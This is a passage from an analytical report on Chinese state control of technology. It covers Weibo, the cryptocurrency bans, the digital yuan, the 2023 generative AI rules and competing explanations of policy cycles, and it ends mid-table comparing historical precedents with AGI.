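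Weibo's valuation suggests that the campaign may have hurt the company. In April 2013, four months before the campaign, Alibaba paid $585.8 million for about 18 per cent of Weibo, which valued the whole company at roughly $3.3 billion. When Weibo listed a year later, it was valued at about $3.4 billion, although its annual revenue had almost tripled. Investors had grown less hopeful about its future, but they had competition from WeChat to worry about as well as censorship, and the price doesn't show how much each mattered.

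Like other internet companies, Weibo had to pay its own censors. When King and colleagues set up their own website to learn how the censorship system worked, their software supplier advised them to hire two or three censors for every 50,000 users. At that rate Weibo would have needed more than 5,000, though a large company could probably manage with fewer.

Weibo's shares began trading on 17 April 2014. On the same day, a Beijing court sentenced a Weibo user named Qin Zhihui to three years in prison for defamation and provoking trouble. His offences included inventing a story that the railway ministry had paid an enormous sum in compensation for a foreigner killed at Wenzhou.

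### Punishment without closure

The authorities permitted Weibo after closing services they trusted less, and let it grow for four years while Sina, its operator, deleted posts. The Wenzhou train crash and the rumours about Bo Xilai showed them how much influence it could have. In 2013 they kept the service open but punished a handful of users, whose posts Sina had allowed, as a warning to others.

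There is no sign that anyone planned this sequence in 2009. But by 2013 the Party would have lost far more by closing Weibo than it had by closing Fanfou. More than 80,000 government agencies and officials had Weibo accounts, and Beijing relied on the platform for news from the provinces. The Party also had time to wait, because nothing that happened on Weibo in those four years threatened the leadership faster than it could respond.

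## How cryptocurrency was banned and replaced with state systems

The authorities could discipline Weibo without closing it because Sina ran it and needed a licence. No company runs Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency. Its inventor, known only as Satoshi Nakamoto, released the software in 2009, and anyone can run it. With nobody to summon, regulators in Beijing targeted the businesses around bitcoin, one kind at a time, between 2013 and 2021, while the central bank developed its own digital currency.

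### What a public blockchain does

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep in identical copies. The software groups new transactions into blocks, and each block carries a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry requires redoing everything after it. Anyone can join a public blockchain, such as bitcoin's, without permission. Some participants, called miners, compete to add the next block by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle a huge number of times, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The guessing uses a great deal of electricity, and that expense stops cheats from rewriting the record.

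China normally lets each citizen convert no more than the equivalent of $50,000 a year into foreign currency. Someone could get round the limit by buying bitcoins with yuan in Shanghai and selling them for dollars in Los Angeles, and no bank would see money cross the border. Bitcoin also competes with the yuan, which only the central bank may issue, and makes payments harder to trace. Its ledger is public but lists addresses instead of names, so the police can follow a payment from one address to the next without knowing who owns either. To identify the owners, they need help from a business that knows its customers, such as an exchange where people swap bitcoins for ordinary money.

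Bitcoin's danger to the yuan was mostly theoretical, since its price can double or halve within months, which makes it impractical for everyday purchases. Capital flight was a more immediate worry. China's foreign reserves fell by about a quarter between mid-2014 and early 2017, partly because people and companies were moving money abroad, though mostly by means other than cryptocurrency.

### Four rounds of restrictions

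| Date | Restriction | Control point |
|---|---|---|
| December 2013 | No bitcoin business for banks and payment companies | Banks and payment companies |
| September 2017 | No coin offerings; exchanges close | Exchanges and companies raising money |
| May 2021 | Action against mining | Provincial governments and the electricity supply |
| September 2021 | No related business of any kind | All the financial control points above, plus internet companies, the company register and the mainland staff of foreign exchanges |

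China first restricted cryptocurrency after a boom in bitcoin. The price of a bitcoin rose more than fiftyfold within a year, to nearly $1,200 in November 2013, and Chinese exchanges had the largest trading volumes in the world that year, according to USCC, a US congressional commission on China. On 5 December the central bank barred banks and payment companies from handling bitcoin. Mcdonald (2013), in *China bars banks from handling bitcoins*, reported that individuals could still trade at their own risk. Exchanges could stay open if they registered with the telecommunications regulator, according to China Daily (2013).

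By 2017 the gambling had spread to initial coin offerings, in which a company raises money by selling its own digital tokens to the public, usually without the checks that apply to shares. Seven agencies banned these sales with immediate effect on 4 September (Norton Rose Fulbright's *China issues announcement to ban fundraising through token offerings* (2017)). The regulators called the sales "disruptive to economic and financial stability" (translated by CoinDesk (2017)). They also barred trading platforms from exchanging tokens or acting as middlemen between buyers and sellers. One bitcoin exchange soon announced that it would close on 30 September (Orrick (2017)).

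The exchanges moved abroad and kept many of their Chinese customers, who could reach them over the internet and pay one another through bank transfers or Alipay. On 21 May 2021 a State Council committee on financial stability called for action against trading and mining. Mining was easier to stop because a large mine uses as much power as a factory, so provincial officials could find it through the electricity company and have it disconnected. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang and Sichuan closed mines over the next few weeks. In June the People's Bank of China called in Alipay and five large banks and warned them about money laundering and the "illegal cross-border transfer of assets", according to its statement *The PBC had a regulatory talk with banks and payment institutions*.

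That September ten bodies, including the central bank, the CAC, the police and the highest court, outlawed what was left of the cryptocurrency business. The People's Bank of China's *Notice on Further Preventing and Resolving the Risks of Virtual Currency Trading* bans swapping one cryptocurrency for another and publishing prices for traders. Internet companies could no longer carry advertisements for such services, and firms could not register with "cryptocurrency" in their names. The agencies couldn't close exchanges abroad, but they made it illegal for those exchanges to serve mainland residents and made their employees in China liable.

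The bans did not make it a crime to own bitcoins. If an investor's deal broke "public order and good morals", the contract was invalid and the investor had to bear the loss. As with Order 195 and the internet, the state concentrated on companies it could find and left most individuals alone.

### How far the mining ban reached

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group, estimates where bitcoin miners are from their machines' internet addresses. It puts China's share of the world's bitcoin computing power at about three quarters in September 2019 and 46 per cent in April 2021, the month before the crackdown. The ban cannot explain this first decline, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New data reveals timeline of China's Bitcoin mining exodus*.

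China's recorded share of Bitcoin mining was zero in July 2021. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reported that the United States had the largest share by the end of August, followed by Kazakhstan and Russia. *Bitcoin mining new data reveal a surprising resurgence*, from Cambridge Judge Business School, reported that China's share was back up to 21.11 per cent in January 2022, second to the United States at 37.84 per cent.

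The figure of zero was almost certainly wrong. The data suggest that some miners had used foreign proxies to make their machines appear to be abroad, until they judged it safe to stop (South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* (2022)). But much of the industry did shut down or leave. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) reports that the bitcoin network's total computing power plunged after the ban, which would not have happened if Chinese miners had only disguised their location.

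More recent figures from Hashrate Index, a commercial data service, are not directly comparable with Cambridge's. They put China's share at 14.06 per cent at the end of 2025, slightly more than at the start of that year, because surplus wind and solar power had made mining attractive again. In January 2026 a raid in Xinjiang took 400,000 machines offline, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *China bans yuan stablecoins and RWA tokenization in new crypto regulation*. Those machines drew 1.3 gigawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Somebody at the local power companies had very probably noticed, and some officials were presumably glad to sell electricity that had no other buyer. By April China's share was 12 per cent, behind the United States and Russia.

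The mining ban, the easiest of the four restrictions to enforce, took away most of China's share of mining but left it the world's third-largest mining country. Trading is harder to measure, but the ban has not fully stopped it either. In November 2025, officials from thirteen bodies admitted that speculation had "resurged", according to the People's Bank of China's *A Joint Meeting convened to Curb Speculations in Virtual Currency Trading*.

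### Blockchains for approved users

Xi Jinping endorsed blockchain technology at a Politburo study session on 24 October 2019 and called for China to take a leading position in it. He wanted shared records for uses such as trade finance, public services and tracking goods, and said nothing in favour of private money. Speculators still took his endorsement for approval of bitcoin and pushed its price up sharply, and state media warned them not to confuse blockchain with bitcoin.

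The Blockchain-based Service Network, which opened for commercial use in April 2020, put that distinction into practice. Its founders included the State Information Center, an institute under the government's planning agency; the state telephone company China Mobile; the bank-card network UnionPay; and a private company called Red Date Technology. The network offers developers ready-made computing capacity in many cities, so small firms can run blockchain applications cheaply.

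On the mainland, these are permissioned blockchains. An operator knows every participant's identity and decides who may keep a copy of the ledger, read it or add to it. Companies can share a record that none of them can secretly alter, and the authorities can still order the operator to remove a user. The network's founders offered public blockchains such as Ethereum through a separate international service.

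Requiring approved operators removed the feature that had made bitcoin dangerous, along with much of what made it new. Bitcoin's complex design exists so that people who trust nobody can agree on a record. If everyone has to trust an approved operator anyway, an ordinary database can often do the same job more cheaply. Permissioned blockchains are most useful where companies must deal with one another but none wants a competitor to control the records, as in shipping or trade credit.

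### How the digital yuan works

The central bank began researching a digital currency in 2014 and piloting it in late 2019, well before the final ban on cryptocurrency, so the digital yuan wasn't a hurried response to bitcoin. Officials also wanted to keep some public money in daily use as cash disappeared and two private apps, Alipay and WeChat Pay, took over most payments.

China issues the digital yuan through a two-tier system. The central bank supplies it to selected commercial banks, which supply it to the public in exchange for ordinary money and run the wallets, usually phone apps. The central bank therefore does not have to serve hundreds of millions of customers itself. The arrangement also gives the commercial banks a role in a system that might otherwise have drained their deposits, since savers could have moved all their money to the central bank in a crisis.

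Privacy in the digital yuan depends on the type of wallet. The lowest category requires only a phone number and has low limits on balances and payments. To hold or spend more, users must move up to one of three higher categories, which require more proof of identity. The central bank calls this "controllable anonymity". Shopkeepers need not learn who is paying, but Chinese phone companies register every number under its owner's real name, so the police can trace even the lowest category of wallet to its owner.

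On 1 January 2026 the central bank turned money in verified digital yuan wallets into deposits on the operating banks' books. CoinGeek's *China shifts digital yuan policy to add wallet interest* quotes an article by Lu Lei, a deputy governor, that describes this as a move from digital cash to digital deposit money. Banks pay interest on these balances but not on those in anonymous wallets, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *China treibt digitalen Yuan (e-CNY) auf breiter Front voran*. This gives users a small incentive to identify themselves. At the rate of 0.05 per cent reported in The Paypers' *China introduces interest on digital BNY to boost adoption* (2026), 10,000 yuan earns five yuan a year.

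The change matters more to the banks, which can now count these balances towards their deposit targets and use them to develop loans and savings products. In April 2026 the authorities more than doubled the number of operating banks, to 22. Reuters' *e-CNY* (2026), which relies on unnamed industry sources, also describes private instructions to banks to promote the currency for lottery draws, electricity charges and government spending. The central bank is also testing "smart contracts", programs that release money automatically when someone meets a set condition. In October it announced an upgraded system for these and other services.

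### Many wallets, few shoppers

According to Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026), people, companies and government bodies had made 4.3 billion digital yuan transactions by the end of September 2026. These were worth about 31 trillion yuan, up from 16.7 trillion ten months earlier. In September alone, they made 99.67 million transactions worth 1.87 trillion yuan. The number of transactions had risen by 12 per cent in a year and their value by 123 per cent.

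The average transaction that month was nearly 19,000 yuan, about twice the figure a year earlier. Few people spend that much at a shop, so most of the growth in value must have come from businesses, banks and government bodies. There were already 230 million personal wallets in November 2025 (People's Daily Online's *人民銀行のデジタル人民元行動プラン 2026年1月1日から実施* (2025)), so even if consumers had made all of September's transactions, they would have made fewer than one for every two wallets.

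The digital yuan is also small beside its competitors. UnionPay cards carried 279 trillion yuan in 2025, nine times what it has carried in nearly seven years. WeChat Pay and Alipay together have about 80 per cent of the mobile payment market. Both connect to bank accounts that already pay interest, and a customer who can pay with either has little reason to open another app.

Alisha Chhangani of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, thinks this is the wrong comparison. *What to watch as China prepares its digital yuan for prime time* (Chhangani, 2026) argues that the central bank wanted to preserve a public form of digital money rather than displace the private apps. That fits the two-tier design and the recent emphasis on government payments. It fits less well with the pressure on banks and the numerical adoption targets that some local governments have set, because officials who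 wanted only a reserve system for emergencies would have little reason to count how many people had opened wallets.

Cross-border payments may suit the digital yuan better. mBridge, a central-bank platform for exchanging official digital currencies directly, had processed 4,047 payments worth 387.2 billion yuan by November 2025. The digital yuan made up about 95 per cent of that. Some of Reuters' sources said Beijing wanted a payment route that would keep working if Washington cut China off from the dollar system. Such a route would be valuable in a war or under sanctions even if ordinary trade hardly used it.

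### Whom the substitute served

The digital yuan is a form of money that the state can track closely. The banks that operate it report transactions to the central bank, and smart contracts can restrict what public money is spent on. But this adds less visibility than it seems to, because Alipay and WeChat Pay already had to send payments involving bank accounts through a clearing house under the central bank from 2018. The Party also regulated those companies and stopped Ant Group's listing, so it never needed the digital yuan to replace them.

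The digital yuan was hardly a substitute for people who wanted cryptocurrency. They had bought bitcoin to speculate, move savings abroad or keep payments private. The digital yuan is useless for speculation and designed to prevent the other two uses. They turned instead to foreign exchanges, private deals and, increasingly, stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose issuers promise to keep them at the value of an ordinary currency, usually the dollar.

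After the ban, a fraudulent platform called Xinkangjia DGCX promised returns of 2 per cent a day and took deposits in the dollar stablecoin Tether. When it collapsed in June 2025, about two million investors lost 13 billion yuan, according to Crypto Valley Journal. The ban on licensed exchanges had not protected these investors, and may have left them without a reputable alternative.

Replacing cryptocurrency with state systems therefore served the state better than it served users. It gave officials a legal way to pursue blockchain research and digital payments, and a reason to say that China was not rejecting a new technology. The state still had to police cryptocurrency use. From January 2027, a State Council regulation will require banks and payment companies to monitor suspicious activity linked to cross-border gambling, including gamblers' use of cryptocurrency (EconoTimes' *China Regulation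 Covers Virtual-Currency Use in Cross-Border Gambling From Jan. 1, 2027* (2026)).

### Stablecoins and tokens in two systems

On 6 February 2026 eight agencies replaced the 2021 ban with a stricter one. Mainland companies and the foreign companies they control may no longer issue cryptocurrency anywhere without approval. No one, foreign or Chinese, may issue a yuan-pegged stablecoin abroad without approval. *China clarifies oversight of virtual currency activities* (Zhou, 2026) quotes the agencies' reason, which is that such coins perform some functions of official money "in a disguised way". Liao, Xia and colleagues, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, expect ordinary commercial projects to have almost no chance of approval. Beijing cannot easily enforce the stablecoin rule against a foreigner with no business in China, but few such issuers could back a yuan coin without access to Chinese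 banks.

The agencies were more flexible about tokenised assets, digital tokens that represent a claim on something such as a bond or a building's rent. They banned the business on the mainland but let companies there use their assets to back tokens sold abroad, under supervision. Some headlines wrongly reported a complete ban. Yu (2026), in *The Latest On China's Policy Re Crypto Currencies And RWA Tokenization*, says this was the first time Beijing had specifically allowed such offshore tokens, although the procedure for some kinds was still unclear.

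Those sales can take place in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own currency and financial laws. Hong Kong introduced licensing for stablecoin issuers in August 2025, received 36 applications that year, and approved two in April 2026: HSBC and a joint venture led by Standard Chartered. Both banks already issue Hong Kong's banknotes. Ant Group and the online retailer JD.com had reportedly paused their plans after the government raised concerns about privately controlled currencies (The Business Times' *Hong Kong grants first stablecoin licences to StanChart joint venture and HSBC* (2026)).

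HSBC launched its coin on 23 October through a payment app with more than 3.3 million users, about 50,000 of whom took it up within two weeks (China Money Network, *Hong Kong Expands Tokenized Debt Trials with Regulated Stablecoins*, 2026). Hong Kong's monetary authority has also tested trading in tokenised government bills. On 25 November it launched a platform for tokenised debt with ten banks as its first direct participants (Shen, *Hong Kong Monetary Authority launches digital asset platform for tokenized debt securities*, 2026). Liao and colleagues describe the city as a kind of regulatory testing ground. Beijing can observe the technology there, behind the border controls that separate Hong Kong's money from the mainland's.

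### What the Party gave up

Bitcoin mining was the most visible loss. A country with most of the network's computing power could in principle block payments or reverse recent ones, and China had that much until about 2020. The Party never tried to use this power, and its ban drove much of China's remaining mining to the United States. The economic loss was modest, since mining employs few people and uses electricity that other industries may need. Chinese companies also kept making most of the world's mining machines.

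China probably lost more by driving out the exchanges. It had the busiest ones in 2013, and their successors abroad earn fees and hold customer records that might have belonged to companies in Beijing or Shanghai. The police now have to ask foreign businesses for information that a licensed Chinese exchange would have had to provide, so the authorities can no longer see some of the trade they had wanted to trace.

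The ban could still do China more harm. Nearly all stablecoins are tied to the dollar, and people used them to move more than $4 trillion in the first seven months of 2025, according to an estimate that CoinGeek cites. The American government encourages them. If foreign traders come to prefer them, China will have kept private digital money out of its own economy but helped leave the world market to the dollar. The digital yuan is Beijing's main response, but an exporter in Brazil can use a dollar stablecoin without opening an account at a Chinese bank.

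## What makes the Party tighten or loosen control

China banned cryptocurrency transactions in September 2021, during a wider campaign against private technology companies. Less than two years later, regulators weakened their draft rules on chatbots after companies and scholars complained. Xi Jinping led the Party throughout, and the Party still feared uncensored information. There are several explanations for such reversals, but none fits every case since 1956.

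### Falling behind and catching up

The Carnegie Endowment explains Chinese AI policy since 2017 as a cycle. Leaders loosen controls and rely on technology for growth when they think China is behind in technology, and they tighten controls when they feel strong. The economy usually reinforces this pattern, because a government with fast growth can accept harm to some companies.

In 2017 leaders thought China was behind in AI, and a State Council plan set the goal of leading the world by 2030. The science ministry ran the effort, with little involvement from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Chinese start-ups attracted 48 per cent of the world's equity investment in AI companies that year, up from 11 per cent in 2016 and ahead of America's 38 per cent. Provinces competed for companies with subsidies and research parks. The government had been creating more than two hundred venture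 funds a year, and it now steered them towards AI, including in inland areas that private investors avoided. Officials did not begin to worry about deepfakes and recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees, until near the end of this period.

By 2020 many in the Party believed China had caught up with the United States in important areas of AI. Its companies dominated the world market for facial recognition. Regulators then cracked down on the biggest private firms. They stopped Ant Group's listing in November 2020, and in April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices. That summer they opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi days after it listed its shares in America. They also destroyed most of the private tutoring industry, which had been worth tens of billions of dollars.

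The CAC became the dominant technology regulator in these years. It issued rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, and its rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. Some provisions, such as a duty to spread "positive energy", were too vague to enforce. But the CAC gained a compulsory register of algorithms and staff who knew how AI companies worked.

Then, in November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies had nothing as good. Washington had restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China a month earlier. China's economy grew by only 3.1 per cent that year, and crowds protested against the Covid lockdowns. By June 2023 youth unemployment had reached 21.3 per cent. Carnegie thinks China's leaders were now willing to give up some control to catch up.

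### The chatbot rules of 2023

The CAC was strict at first. On 11 April 2023 it published draft rules for generative AI (translated in full in Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*). The draft treated a company as the producer of everything its chatbot wrote and required that content to be "true and accurate". No developer could guarantee this, because language models sometimes generate false statements.

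Scholars held meetings and published suggested changes. Baidu, which had released an invitation-only chatbot a month earlier, lobbied quietly. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think comments from Baidu, SenseTime, other companies and government-linked research institutes influenced the final text. The CAC approved that text internally on 23 May, only 13 days after the consultation closed, and issued it with six other agencies on 10 July. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* (2023) called the three-month turnaround unusually quick.

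The final rules were easier on companies in several ways:

- The draft's wording appeared to cover research and development. The final text exempts companies, universities and institutes that do not offer a service to the public.
- The draft told providers to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. They now only have to take effective measures to improve it.
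- If a chatbot produced forbidden content, the draft gave the provider three months to retrain it so that it would not do so again. The final rules drop that deadline, but the provider must stop the output, remove it and report it.
- The draft required a security assessment for every public service. The final rules require one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, although that description fits most popular chatbots.
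- The CAC removed a clause on users' real names and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, according to the Law Library of Congress. The fine was worth about $14,000, so Baidu would hardly have noticed it.

The political rules barely changed. Chatbots still had to reflect "socialist core values" and not encourage subversion or separatism. Sun and Zeng interpret the final rules as letting inspectors demand the training data and algorithms themselves, whereas the draft had asked only for descriptions. The CAC can also have other agencies block foreign chatbots that break Chinese rules. The changes therefore relieved companies of impossible technical duties while preserving the Party's power over political content.

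Leaders also put off a broader AI law. The State Council had listed a draft among the priorities in its legislative plan of 31 May 2023, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, but the government chose to add to its existing rules piece by piece.

The softer text fits Carnegie's cycle, but the CAC would probably have had to change the draft even in a boom, because nobody could have met its standard of accuracy. Carnegie also suggests that the CAC relaxed because a chatbot's forbidden remark about Tiananmen reaches only one reader, while a Weibo post can reach millions. The CAC's audits seem to have reassured it that companies could control their models' political output, and it registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. If the CAC relaxed because it trusted its censorship, it might have done the same if China had been ahead.

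### Where the cycle goes wrong

Carnegie's growth figures do not fit the economic half of its argument very well. Growth was about 6.5 per cent a year in the permissive period after 2017, but averaged about 5.3 per cent while regulators were cracking down in 2020 and 2021 (2.3 per cent in the first year and 8.4 per cent in the second). Leaders may have cared more about how quickly China recovered from the pandemic than about the average. Still, their confidence in Chinese technology explains the timing better than the state of the economy does.

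The two influences diverged in 2025. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January, restored leaders' confidence, but venture investment in Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in the first quarter from a year earlier. State-owned companies and indebted local governments led the rush to use DeepSeek's models. In March regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. The CAC was also leading work on a digital ID that would give the government more data about internet users and give companies less. Carnegie saw the labeling rules and the digital ID as early signs of tightening, but it did not predict how far the Party would go while the economy was weak.

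Among the older cases, the cycle fits Deng's reforms well. He told scientists in 1978 that China needed them because it was far behind, and he approved the 863 Program for the same reason. The cycle also fits cryptocurrency, since China led the world in trading and mining before restricting them.

The cycle explains the Anti-Rightist Campaign very poorly. The Party courted scientists in January 1956 because China lagged behind the Soviet Union, but China lagged just as far in July 1957, when Mao turned on natural scientists. The cycle does not explain the early internet much better, since China was far behind but built the controls along with the network.

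### Foreign threats

Foreign threats do more to explain mobilisation, the concentration of money and people on one goal. American nuclear threats came before Mao's decision to build the bomb, and Reagan's missile-defence plan prompted the letter that started the 863 Program.

A milder shock may have helped start the AI drive. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the Korean master Lee Sedol at the board game go, and more than 280 million people in China watched. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in a match that the authorities banned websites from streaming live. The national AI plan appeared less than two months later. The 2016 match is more likely to have influenced the plan, because a document involving so many ministries probably took longer than two months to write. An opinion article from the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank,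 instead presents Ke's defeat as the turning point.

American limits on chip exports had a clearer effect. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) finds that they pushed Chinese AI policy towards self-reliance. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for AI hardware and software that China could control on its own, and the state has set up an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups. But developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei's chips by then, and RAND attributes most of the industry's growth to private companies.

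A foreign threat can make the Party trust its experts less even as it needs them more. Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border in 1969, and Beijing feared a larger war. That same year, investigators began to purge the nuclear weapons base in Qinghai. Fear of an attack gave the government good reason to keep its warhead designers at work, but it probably also made charges of sabotage easier to believe. Rivalry with America has likewise led the Party to tighten control over AI researchers by limiting their travel. But foreign threats can hardly explain why the Party disciplined Weibo's celebrities in 2013.

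### Control points

Another explanation is that the Party tolerates a technology when it can govern many users through a few points of control. The internet and Weibo fit this explanation, and so does the ban on trading bitcoin, which has no operator to regulate. The final chatbot rules fit too, since they leave laboratories mostly alone and focus on when a company offers a model to the public.

This explains the Party's methods better than its timing. The authorities blocked Facebook in July 2009, when the internet gateways were no less secure than a year earlier. Ant needed licences and official permission to sell shares, so regulators already had plenty of power over it, and they used that power to stop the sale.

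Cryptocurrency fits this explanation less well than it first seems to. Exchanges and large mines were good control points, and the Party could have licensed them, as Hong Kong now licenses stablecoin issuers. Instead, it closed them because it disliked what their customers were doing.

In 1957 the Party could reach nearly every scientist through a state employer, a personnel file and a housing allocation, which made the purge easy to carry out. Such control points let the Party choose between tolerance and punishment, but something else must determine which it chooses.

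### Leaders and ministries

The top leader often decides whether the Party tightens or loosens control. Mao invited criticism in the spring of 1957 and ordered a counterattack on the critics weeks later. Deng backed the scientists' proposal for the 863 Program in two days. In both cases, other officials could argue about the details but not the decision itself.

Xi is harder to fit into this explanation, because he led the Party through the boom of 2017, the crackdown and the relaxation of 2023. If his preferences explain all three, they must have changed each time, and we need to know why. His fear of losing control may well be constant while his estimate of what the Party loses by tightening control rises and falls, which leads back to Carnegie's cycle.

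Ministries have interests of their own. In China, the order in which agencies sign a regulation indicates their rank. The National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency whose main job is economic growth, signed the 2023 chatbot rules second, after the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and ahead of five others. Sun and Zeng note that the CAC had a smaller role in the final text than in the draft, and that other agencies would be responsible for promoting AI.

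The CAC itself approved the softer text in May, which suggests that the planners did not simply defeat the censors. Carnegie thinks the planning agency rose because leaders had already decided they needed growth. On that view, the rivalry between agencies was mostly a result of the policy change.

The 863 Program is better evidence that officials' own interests matter. After 1992, ministry officials took control of the program's funding from scientists because they thought whoever paid should decide. China was still well behind the leading countries, so if the cycle held, the scientists would have been given more freedom.

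### Technology that helps the police

For some technologies, the Party does not have to give up control, though all these explanations assume that it does. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested this on facial recognition, which lets the police pick out one person from a crowd on camera.

They collected 9,267 reports of protests, political demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with nearly three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 that police and other security bodies had signed with facial-recognition companies. Then they looked at what happened in each prefecture, an area roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings, in the three months after unrest.

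Police bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much it normally varies, purchases in the next quarter rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Something else might have caused both, such as a local boom that brought protests and tax revenue. To address this, Beraja and colleagues also measured the effect using only the unrest that weather could predict. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in one city protest too, but it has no obvious connection with the police budget. Measured this way, the effect on purchases was even larger.

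Whether the technology reduced unrest was harder to establish. The police bought most of it where they expected trouble, so a simple comparison might have linked facial recognition to more protests. The researchers instead looked at weather that normally favoured unrest, and found that it led to less unrest in places with more facial recognition. One standard deviation more of the technology cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, or by about half if the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems themselves mattered. Some of these estimates are only just statistically significant, so they are less certain than the finding about purchases.

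The companies benefited too. Within two years of a first contract from a security agency in a place with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. Many of the extra products were for commercial customers. Companies with these contracts were also more likely to start exporting, though the study found only 176 export deals in all. It found no sign that companies without contracts lost out.

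So spending on repression funded innovation, and innovation made repression more effective. But Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI. They could not tell whether investment in facial recognition drew talent away from other fields. According to Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, Beraja also accepts earlier research finding that democratic institutions produce more growth over time. The contracts they studied run only to 2019, just before the Party's harsh treatment of technology companies it had encouraged.

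This explanation also fits the Golden Shield and the digital yuan, but it fails for technologies that help both the state and its critics. Weibo posts alerted officials to strikes and also helped strikes spread, so Weibo's usefulness to the police was not enough to determine how the Party would treat it. Nuclear weapons did not threaten the Party at home, yet the Party still purged many of the people who made them.

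### The cases side by side

The table codes each case on five conditions. "Mass access" means ordinary people could use the technology, and "lag" means how far China trailed in the relevant field.

| Case and result | Foreign threat | Lag | Mass access | Control points | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists courted, 1956: looser | High: American nuclear threats | High: the science plan aimed at Soviet levels | Low: trained specialists | Strong: state employers | Mao: wanted the bomb |
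| Scientists purged, 1957–58: tighter | High: no settlement with America | High: still relied on Soviet experts | Low: trained specialists | Strong: the same employers | Mao: alarmed by criticism |
| Foreign-trained scientists, 1949–66: mixed | High: many degrees came from enemy countries | High: few people had trained in China | Low: a few thousand people | Strong: files, job assignment, exit permits | Mao and Zhou: protected some |
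| Weapons staff shielded, 1955–66: looser | High: America, then the Soviet Union too | High: no bomb until 1964 | None: closed sites | Strong: one commission | Mao: backed Zhou and Nie |
| Weapons staff purged, 1969–71: tighter | High: fighting on the Soviet border | Medium: had a hydrogen bomb but no long-range missile | None: closed sites | Strong: army control | Mao: Nie had lost his post |
| 863 Program, 1986–91: looser | Medium: rival programmes, no expected attack | High: could not import the newest technology | None: expert committees | Strong: the State Council wrote the rules | Deng: approved it in two days |
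| Internet, 1994–2005: mixed | Low: trade with the West was growing | High: full connection only in 1994 | High: 100 million users by 2005 | Strong: few gateways | Jiang Zemin, then Hu Jintao: wanted growth and order |
| Weibo, 2009–13: looser, then tighter | Low: a Chinese company ran it | Low: had replaced Twitter at home | High: 60 million daily users | Strong: one licensed company | Hu, then Xi: Xi wanted firmer control |
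| Cryptocurrency, 2013–21: tighter | Low: the worry was capital flight | Low: led in trading, then mining | High: anyone could buy | Mixed: exchanges and power supply, but no operator | Xi: backed blockchain, not private money |
| Platform companies, 2020–22: tighter | Medium: trade war with America | Low: leaders thought China had caught up | High: hundreds of millions of users | Strong: licences and listings | Xi: wanted to limit private wealth |
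| Chatbot rules, 2023: looser than the draft | High: limits on chip imports | High: ChatGPT | High: open to the public | Strong: approval before release | Xi: wanted to catch up |

The most useful comparisons are between cases that are mostly alike. The first two rows have the same codes for threat, lag, mass access and control points, but the Party did opposite things, so only Mao's change of mind is left to explain the difference. The table omits fear of unrest at home, which may explain that change, since the Hungarian uprising had worried him. Adding it would not produce a simple rule, because the protests of late 2022 came just before a relaxation.

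The last two rows have the same leader, a mass public and strong control points. Between the two, China went from feeling level with America to feeling behind, and the foreign threat grew. The pair therefore supports Carnegie's view of technological confidence and the foreign-threat explanation equally well. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where China fell behind without facing more foreign pressure. The early internet is the closest case, and its result was mixed.

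The comparisons suggest that technological lag is a reasonable guide to AI policy since 2017, a period in which the Party has had one leader and strong control points throughout. But lag poorly predicts how a leader will act when he feels personally threatened, as Mao did in 1957.

Even that conclusion rests on very little evidence. The table has 11 rows, but five conditions with two levels each would give 32 combinations. The rows also aren't independent, because some of the same scientists appear in four of them. Anyone who codes a case also knows how it ended, and can easily decide afterwards that leaders who tightened control must have felt confident. An observer in 1965 would probably have expected the weapons scientists to remain safe. Carnegie's account of the split after DeepSeek is a fairer test because its researchers described the conditions before anyone knew the result.

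The cases also overrepresent successes. Official historians have written at length about the bomb and the satellite, and researchers can still study Weibo because it survived. Researchers know much less about the proposals that Zhou's commission turned down in the 1960s, or about the companies that entrepreneurs never started after Ant's listing failed.

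## Which precedents AGI resembles

AGI would not closely match any of the eleven cases. Building it takes scarce chips, a great deal of electricity and a small number of experts, much as Nie Rongzhen's bomb programme needed uranium and physicists. But hundreds of millions of people might then use it on their phones, as they use WeChat. The Party kept the bomb secret and let the public use the internet through filtered gateways, so the AI policy one expects depends on which precedent one reasons from.

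The table compares the main precedents with AGI as companies are now trying to build it. A finished system might look different.

| Feature | Weapons programme | Internet and Weibo | Cryptocurrency | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who builds it | State institutes under one commission | State networks, private platforms | Anyone who runs the software | Mostly private companies |
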